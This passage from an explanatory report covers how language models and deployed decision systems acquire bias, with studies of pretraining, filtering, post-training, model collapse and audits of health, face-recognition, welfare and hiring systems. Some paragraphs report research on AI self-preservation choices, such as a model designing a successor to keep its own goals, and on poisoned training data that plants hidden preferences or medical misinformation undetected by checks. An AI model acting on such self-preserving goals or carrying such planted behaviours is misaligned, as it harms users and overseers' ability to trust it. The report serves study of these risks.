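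These tests measure which sentences a model assigns a high probability, and a chatbot's answers to users may differ. Another test, BBQ, uses questions about short passages. One passage mentions a janitor and a scientist, and the question is which of them failed classes in high school. Unless the passage includes that information, the correct answer is that it can't be determined. BBQ is closer to real use but works poorly on small or partly trained models. Yahia and colleagues found that some of these models tended to choose the same answer letter regardless of the question, which can make a biased model appear neutral.

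### How early a model acquires stereotypes

Yahia and colleagues ran such tests on more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish both the checkpoints and the training text. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, bias rose most sharply within the first 6.8% of pretraining and changed little overall after that. In a separate run from the same starting point, the score on CrowS-Pairs, a bias benchmark, rose from 46% to 54% in 5,000 training steps and reached 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of the full pretraining. General language ability improved rapidly over the same period.

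Yahia and colleagues suspected that the model was learning stereotypes from words that often appear together. They counted how often pairs of words occurred within 40 words of each other in samples of the training text, and calculated

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

Here u is a word for a group and v is a description. This measure, pointwise mutual information, is 0 if the two words appear near each other as often as chance would predict, 1 if they do so twice as often, and −1 if they do so half as often. If "Italy" appears near "lazy" twice as often as chance predicts and near "diligent" half as often, the text favours the stereotype by the difference between the two scores, 1 − (−1), or 2.

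Before training, this figure was unrelated to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the more strongly the text favoured the stereotype in a pair, the more strongly the model tended to favour it. The relation held after Yahia and colleagues controlled for sentence length and word frequency, and it lasted through post-training. It is still a correlation, and text that often puts "Italy" near "lazy" may also differ from other text in tone or subject.

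### Changing the seed or the recipe

Chance also affects a model's biases. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. The models' CrowS-Pairs scores differed by up to 3.9 percentage points overall and by up to 19.4 points on physical appearance. The test has only 72 pairs about appearance, so the 19.4-point gap is 14 pairs. A developer who compared two models on that topic could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the training data.

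To test the data itself, Yahia and colleagues used 25 one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. Some mixtures kept only the documents that a quality classifier scored in the top 10%.

| Collection filtered to its top 10% | Change in CrowS-Pairs score | Change in StereoSet score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and Common Crawl | +3.70 points | +2.00 points |
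| DCLM-Baseline | −1.85 points | +1.00 point |

Only the text was meant to differ, so this is an experiment and not just a correlation. But each figure compares single training runs. Among the ten Pythia models, the standard deviation of the CrowS-Pairs score was 1.21 points. If scores vary as much by chance here, the difference between two runs on identical text would have a standard deviation of √2 × 1.21, or about 1.7 points. The fall of 1.85 could then easily be due to chance, and the rise of 3.70 is only about twice that standard deviation.

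The effects of other changes to the training data were equally hard to predict. Removing Reddit from one collection brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a mix of two collections, with three-quarters of the text from one of them, scored 63.5% on StereoSet, although neither collection alone produced a score above 62%. A developer therefore has no good reason to assume that text with a high quality score will produce a less stereotyped model.

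### Editing the text and training again

A more precise experiment changes only the sentences that researchers suspect of causing a behaviour. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Researchers choose test questions that show the behaviour, find the training documents that might cause it, edit those documents, and repeat the stretch of training that included them.

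Nadkarni and colleagues studied gender bias using sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, such as one in which a developer argues with a designer because "she" disliked the design. The model has to identify whom the pronoun refers to, and it shows gender bias if it does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession. The researchers found documents that mentioned these professions, changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender, and retrained OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Bias fell in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female.

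This shows that pronouns near professions are a cause of the bias, which the correlation alone could not show. They are not the only cause, since some bias remained. Similarly, documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, help models learn it but are not the only reason they do. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced recent documents of this kind, the models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer.

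The retraining covered only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, and the tests followed immediately, so the effect might fade over the rest of pretraining. The edits also made some of the text less accurate. For example, changing "he" to "she" in a document about a male engineer weakens a stereotype but adds an error. A rule that data must be both unbiased and free of errors would impose conflicting requirements here.

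Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, repeated all of pretraining, which was practical because their models learn from only about 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the training text 59% larger. Bias then no longer grew as it had in the original model. Language ability suffered at first, but longer training nearly closed the gap. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the balance between genders mattered more than the repetition. In another experiment, removing toxic sentences reduced bias more than removing an equal amount of other text.

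Balancing the labels did not stop image systems from amplifying gender differences, because the pictures contained other clues. Swapping the gendered words in a sentence works better for text, perhaps because it directly changes one of the main clues. But simple swaps can produce odd sentences, so *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a large model to write more natural versions. This reduced measured gender bias in smaller models without harming their language ability.

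### Adding toxic text on purpose

One experiment supports training on broad data and correcting the model afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, kept the amount of C4 text constant, and trained each version twice.

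As expected, more 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts that includes hostile remarks about minorities. An automated tool rated the answers, and lower scores are better.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
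| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal calculations while it writes. A model represents text as a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction, or pattern of changes, in that list. To reduce toxicity, steering pushes the numbers away from that direction. If the direction overlaps with those of harmless concepts, steering will damage those concepts as well. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measured it as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ|, where vᵢ is the direction of one concept and vⱼ is that of any other, each scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap.

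In a toy model, a rare concept overlapped less with others once the training data included more examples of it. Li and colleagues think the same happens with toxicity, so that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity only vaguely and a correction cannot target it precisely. In line with this, simple classifiers that read the models' internal numbers recognised toxic text slightly better in the model trained on 4chan.

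Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest toxicity score in the table, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) from 2.62 to 3.23. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under weak steering, with a toxicity of 16.3 and an error of 2.65, and the clean model under strong steering, with a toxicity of 19.8 and an error of 2.88. The 4chan model does better on both measures. On a second set of prompts, weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean one, and again did less damage to text prediction.

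The benefit for steering peaked when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and Li and colleagues warn that other developers would have to find their own best share by experiment. The models were small and learned from at most 26 billion tokens (words or word fragments), far fewer than commercial models. The baseline data was unusually clean. Ordinary web text already contains some abuse, so the experiment is a better argument for filtering less than for adding forum posts. Without correction, the 4chan model would have been worse to release than the baseline model.

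### What filtering experiments found

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead studied the effect of removing harmful text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then received the same kind of safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which often weakens earlier safety training even though it is unrelated to safety. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

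| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model never learned to recognise harmful material. The rewritten pages kept the information but added context. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child.

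The researchers also inserted a special marker into unsafe text during pretraining, then had the model avoid wording likely to lead to the marker when it wrote answers. This lowered the success rate of harmful requests further, to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only in later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. In this case, keeping flawed data and labeling the flaw worked better than deleting it.

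Filtering did help in another experiment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on stories and articles about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked each what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. In one question, an AI can design its successor to follow its developers' goals or to preserve its own.

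| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, questions based on articles | Harmful choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, so the model could have learned those answers almost directly. But the researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, and the model improved just as much on those. Adding the documents lowered average performance on general tests by at most 4 percentage points.

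The difference also remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with extra bad examples also made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that more exposure to a fault can make it easier to correct.

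In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They found that filtering can durably prevent a model from learning specialised scientific knowledge, which appears in few documents and is hard to guess. They suspect that filtering works less well against general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't require precise knowledge. Tice and colleagues' results don't fully fit this explanation, because filtering did reduce a general tendency in their experiments, although less than good examples did.

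Bad examples seem more dangerous when they come late in training. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports the effect of mixing a small share of unsafe examples into the further training of three existing models. On one test, the rate of unsafe answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 62% to 86%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the toxic text came first and the correction afterwards. So a developer who trains on a broad range of data still has reason to choose the final examples carefully.

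Researchers disagree about when good examples help most. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found more benefit from starting at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through, whereas Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from the last 10% of training before post-training. The two studies measured different behaviours, so both may be right.

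Filters also miss harmful influences that are not visible in any single document. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on 8,747 examples that carried a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan. People and AI models had screened the examples for any sign of this preference, and neither a keyword search nor a check by a leading language model detected anything. The model named Reagan as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before training and 98.4% afterwards. Wang and colleagues built the examples for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary text has such effects. But the checks that failed are similar to those many developers use.

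Filtering also reduces coverage, as C4's word list showed. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. They concluded that the filters reduce harmful text but leave vulnerable groups even less represented. Targeting individual words instead of deleting whole documents might avoid some of this loss. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that identifies the words in training data that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence. The method reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models.

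Developers can combine filtering with later correction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details before pretraining, then training a separate model on safety and transferring what it learned to the final model.

### Whether post-training removes a bias or hides it

Maini and colleagues' experiment gives one reason to doubt that later training can correct what a model learned in pretraining. After safety training, all their models refused nearly every harmful request, whatever text they had been pretrained on. Differences appeared only after further training on mathematics problems, when the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, which shows that safety training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

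Yahia and colleagues looked for something similar inside models by measuring how much more probable stereotyped sentences were than the alternatives in three models, before and after post-training. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. The preference fell slightly in all three models for stereotypes about race. Post-training therefore had no consistent effect on the strength of stereotypes in these models.

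They then traced where the stereotypes came from in each model's calculations. They scrambled the model's representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotyped sentence. Next they restored the original internal numbers at one point at a time and calculated

(preference after restoring − preference when scrambled) / (original preference − preference when scrambled).

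A value of 1 means restoring that point brought back the whole preference, and 0 means it brought back none of it. The same points mattered before and after post-training. Numbers copied from the earlier version of a model worked in the later version almost as well as the later version's own numbers. The researchers altered the models' calculations and observed the result, so this is evidence of cause, but it concerns a model's internal workings and not its training text.

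But it applies only to small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and to tests of sentence probability. Post-training, which teaches a model how to answer people, could change those answers a great deal while barely changing the probabilities of unrelated sentences. The largest developers may also do far more to reduce bias than the makers of these open models did.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies biases in reasoning rather than stereotypes. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although both rates mean the same thing. The paper measures 32 such biases by comparing a model's answers to neutral and slanted versions of a question.

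In one study, researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating each combination with three random seeds. Models had more similar biases when they shared the same pretraining than when they shared instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the instruction data caused the biases. A comparison of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave a similar result.

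The experiment changed the models' fine-tuning data but not their pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text, so the result shows that something about the pretrained model matters more than the instruction data, but not that the text is responsible. Fine-tuning also had an effect. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort logical judgement, scored from −1 to 1, both models scored close to 0 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as fine-tuning bringing out hidden tendencies from pretraining.

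Earlier chatbots showed bias that was hidden from users. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, which was then among the most advanced. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave largely positive descriptions. But when shown remarks in African American English, with no mention of race, the models associated the speakers with negative traits and less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had improved the answers to direct questions without reducing the prejudice against the dialect. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is evidence about how post-training could fail, not about current systems.

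In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported a similar gap in eight later chatbots. The chatbots seemed unbiased on standard tests that asked about social groups openly. The researchers adapted a psychological test in which people quickly sort words into categories, and asked the chatbots to pair words for social groups with other words. The pairings followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The chatbots also discriminated in tasks where they had to make decisions about people. This is stronger evidence of bias than the word pairings, which may show only that the models had learned the stereotypes, as they would need to do to recognise them.

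Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that developers should stop relying on fixes made after training. They recall that when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not change the model. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study how biases develop during training, so that developers can intervene before a bias sets in.

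Their criticism is strongest where people can get around the fix, by fine-tuning a model they have downloaded or by wording a request in an unexpected way. It is weaker for a system that the developer controls and tests thoroughly, because only the system's behavior affects users. In one test of deliberate attacks, Li and colleagues' steered models held up better if they had trained on toxic text, with 38.5% of attacks succeeding compared with 46% for the clean model. Later correction can therefore work well, but a developer has to test for the bias indirectly and repeat the tests after any further training.

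### False statements in training text

Stereotypes and abuse are common in web text, and a model learns them from many sources. Much smaller amounts of false information about a specialised subject can affect a model's answers. In 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made the model more likely to give harmful medical answers. The altered models did as well as unaltered ones on standard medical tests.

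That share is one token in 100,000. Random label errors tend to average out, as the theory of label noise predicts, but false statements that all err in the same direction do not, especially when the training text says little else on the subject. Training data that is 99.999% accurate would therefore not guarantee a safe medical chatbot. A developer who relied on the standard tests would also have missed the problem.

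### Training on model-generated text

As AI writes more of the text on the web, future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2024 that this could lead to "model collapse". In their experiments, each model trained on text from the one before it, and the results got worse over the generations, with rare content disappearing first.

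Sampling explains much of this collapse. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates 1,000 documents to train the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the disease to learn from or pass on. Small groups and unusual dialects can disappear from the training data for the same reason, so collapse is partly a problem of representation.

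Critics replied that developers do not normally throw away the original text. In their experiments, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing that data, and performance no longer deteriorated from one generation to the next. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is n times that of the first if new data replace old, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first if data accumulate.

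The two results are compatible because they come from different practices. Shumailov and colleagues also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. The remaining dispute is over which practice the future web will resemble. Old human text will remain, but it may become a small share of the total, and new human writing on recent events may be hard to tell from AI text.

Deliberately chosen AI text can also be useful. Language models produced the rewritten pages in Maini and colleagues' experiment and the stories of well-behaved AI in Tice and colleagues', and both improved the models trained on them. In each case the researchers decided what the text should contain and, in the more successful versions, mixed it with human writing. To avoid collapse, a developer should therefore focus more on keeping the original human text and checking that rare subjects are still present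 than on excluding every AI-written document.

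## Studies of systems in use

Outsiders who study a system in use can rarely change one feature of its training data and train it again, as an experimenter can. They may see only the system's scores, its decisions and what later happened to the people concerned, so they can often measure a bias but not identify its source.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used system at a large teaching hospital, with records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3%.

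The system did not use race, so the researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured medical need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally sick. But at the programme's cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure.

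To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was label bias. The developer had used the cost of a patient's care as the label the system learned to predict, assuming that care costs more for sicker people. It usually does, but Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

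The researchers could establish this without the developer's training data because they knew what the system was meant to predict. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, which suggests that the main problem was not a shortage of Black patients in the training data, since that would probably have made the system predict their costs badly. The researchers then trained their own models on the hospital's records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the models predicted cost and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

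That is still well below 46.5%, partly because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, whereas a real system has to predict them. The new label may make people with poor access to care seem healthier than they are, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the records.

News reports identified the developer as Optum, a large health-services company. Optum replied that its model predicted costs accurately, as intended, and that hospitals should combine the score with other information, including their doctors' judgement. The model did predict costs accurately, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care. The fault lay in training the model to predict cost and in using its predictions to measure need. Optum worked with the researchers on a remedy. In its national data on 3.7 million patients, Black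 patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and a score that combined predictions of health and cost reduced that gap by 84%.

### Gender classification before and after an audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted them by gender and by lighter or darker skin. Microsoft's service classified 94% of all the faces correctly but misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. Each of the three services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

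Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
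| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies in the first audit improved a great deal, while the two companies added in the second did about as badly as the others had before. This suggests that bad publicity, and not just general progress in the field, prompted the improvement. But the researchers did not choose the companies at random. They also reused the same photographs, so the updated systems may do less well on other faces.

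Neither audit could show why the services failed, because the training data were private. The results fit representation bias, and so does Microsoft's account of how it fixed its service. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, collected new pictures with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Because it made these changes together, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the data. The audits show that the error gap was avoidable, at least on these photographs. They also show a fault in the companies' testing, since a breakdown by skin tone and gender would have revealed the problem before release.

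IBM reported that the new version of its system was wrong about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in a similar set of pictures, a much lower rate than Raji and Buolamwini found. Amazon objected that the audit had tested facial analysis, not facial recognition, which uses different technology and training data.

### Face recognition errors by group

Amazon is right to distinguish facial analysis from facial recognition. Facial analysis estimates attributes of a face, such as gender or age, while facial recognition estimates whether two photographs show the same person and need not estimate that person's gender. A company could fix one and leave the other unchanged.

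The main public source of figures on face recognition is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared the rates of false negatives (failures to match two pictures of the same person) and false positives (matches between pictures of different people) across demographic groups. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100, and were generally higher for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

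The effect of such a gap depends on the task. A phone makes a one-to-one comparison, and a false negative means only that its owner has to try again. Police often run a one-to-many search, which compares a suspect's picture with a whole database. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million for one group and 50 in a million for another. Searching a million pictures of strangers from the suspect's own group would then produce about one false match for a suspect from the first group and 50 for a suspect from the second.

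NIST tests finished software and does not see the training data. In its tests of one-to-one matching, many algorithms from American developers had far more false positives for Asian faces than for white ones, while algorithms developed in Asia showed no such dramatic difference. NIST suggested that more diverse training data might explain this, but noted that it had not studied the cause. The comparison is reasonable evidence of representation bias, though developers in different countries may also differ in their methods.

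Some algorithms avoided the problem. NIST reported in 2019 that, in one-to-many searches, the algorithms with the most equal error rates were also among the most accurate. *FRTE Demographics*, where NIST continues to publish results for newer algorithms, shows how both error rates vary by age, sex and race. NIST last updated the main table for one-to-one matching in March 2025. Slides by Grother with results up to 2026 describe broad and lasting gains in accuracy, and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

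The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replies that NIST tests every algorithm submitted, including many at an early stage, and that companies are less likely to sell the poor ones. It also attributes most errors to poor pictures. Both points are plausible, and they make an average over all 189 algorithms a bad guide to any one product. But a good product's results don't protect people whose police force or local shop uses a worse one.

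According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false matches by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Officers could have ruled her out by watching the footage, so the arrest was also a failure in how police used the system, whatever caused the false match. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores, and noted that false positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

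### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam wanted software, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, and it tried to fix the system before using it on the public. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the effort. Lighthouse Reports investigated the system with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and they published their findings in 2025.

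Smart Check gave each application a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. It sent applications with a score above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The training data came from past investigations, so they had selective labels. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people who received benefits. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement.

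Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of the original model's fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

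The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the others. The city chose to equalise the third measure, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

This choice left a gap between the two groups that the city's measure could not show. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, then among those who did not warrant investigation, it would still have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

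The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

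Software trained on the caseworkers' investigations therefore had the opposite nationality bias from theirs. Rambachan and Roth's theory predicts this if caseworkers set a lower bar for investigating Dutch applicants, since the additional investigations would find real problems less often. Nobody has tested that explanation in Amsterdam, and biased labels could have produced the same result.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases carry the label. If each labelled non-Western case counts as five-sixths of a case and each unlabelled one as 1.25 cases, the weighted totals are 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled. Swapping the two weights gives the same totals for the Western cases, so the weighted data no longer contain any link between nationality and the label. Reweighting had worked in laboratory tests, and it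 seemed to work here. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share.

However, the gap between groups in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates the theorems. They rule out equality on every measure at once when base rates differ, but they do not imply that every improvement on one measure must worsen another.

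From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

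In the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than a staff member could. The city based those claims on tests done before the pilot. When the pilot contradicted both, the city shelved the system in November 2023. According to *MIT Technology Review*, the city found the system was "still not fair and effective".

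Lighthouse Reports had unusually good access to the system, including its code, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. It could not exactly reproduce its earlier split of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

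The audit can explain the excess of investigations fairly well. A model trained on cases where more than half were worth investigating will tend to overestimate risk in a population where far fewer are. The fault was in the data, but the design failed to correct it, since the city could have set a higher cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The weights may have corrected a pattern in the old cases that the new applicants did not share, and some of the difference may be chance, as the pilot lasted only three months. Amsterdam's experience is therefore weak evidence against reweighting in general, but it is good evidence that a successful test on old cases is not enough to justify using a system on new ones.

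### Hiring games trained on current staff

The vendor pymetrics also corrected its models before employers used them. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The model therefore measured whether applicants resembled current staff, which is a doubtful stand-in for whether they would do the job well.

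The study mentioned at the start of this report, by Bommasani and colleagues, examined the recommendations these models made from 2018 to 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use to detect possible discrimination, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is too large to be chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80% threshold.

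A pooled figure can conceal large differences, as in this invented example.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.40 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and these received 26% of all applications from Black people. About 5% failed it for Asian applicants, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people. The true numbers may be higher, because most applicants did not state their race and the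 researchers left out positions with too few who did.

These results appeared even though the games record no names or schools and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers paid by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that the training procedure constrained the models to avoid such disparities. One possible reason is that the people on whom pymetrics checked a model differed from those who later applied for the job.

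The audit establishes the disparity but not its cause. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that they had no causal evidence. She guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and added that the employees who served as examples were probably not very diverse. The researchers had the models' scores but could not see how pymetrics developed the models. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they cannot say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

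*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. The company's earlier analysis pooled all positions and found nothing that called for scrutiny. The calculations were correct, but US guidelines assess hiring separately for each job. Bana advises employers to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This would also provide outcomes for applicants who would otherwise have been rejected, which selective labels leave out.

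Employers who buy such software usually cannot retrain it, and corrections to its output may not work as intended. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes tests of these corrections on a vendor's system that warns university advisers about struggling students. One method changed no predictions when applied to gender, but when applied to international students it removed a further 4% of them from the list of students who needed attention, without reassessing their risk. The method treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one.

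### The lawsuit against Workday

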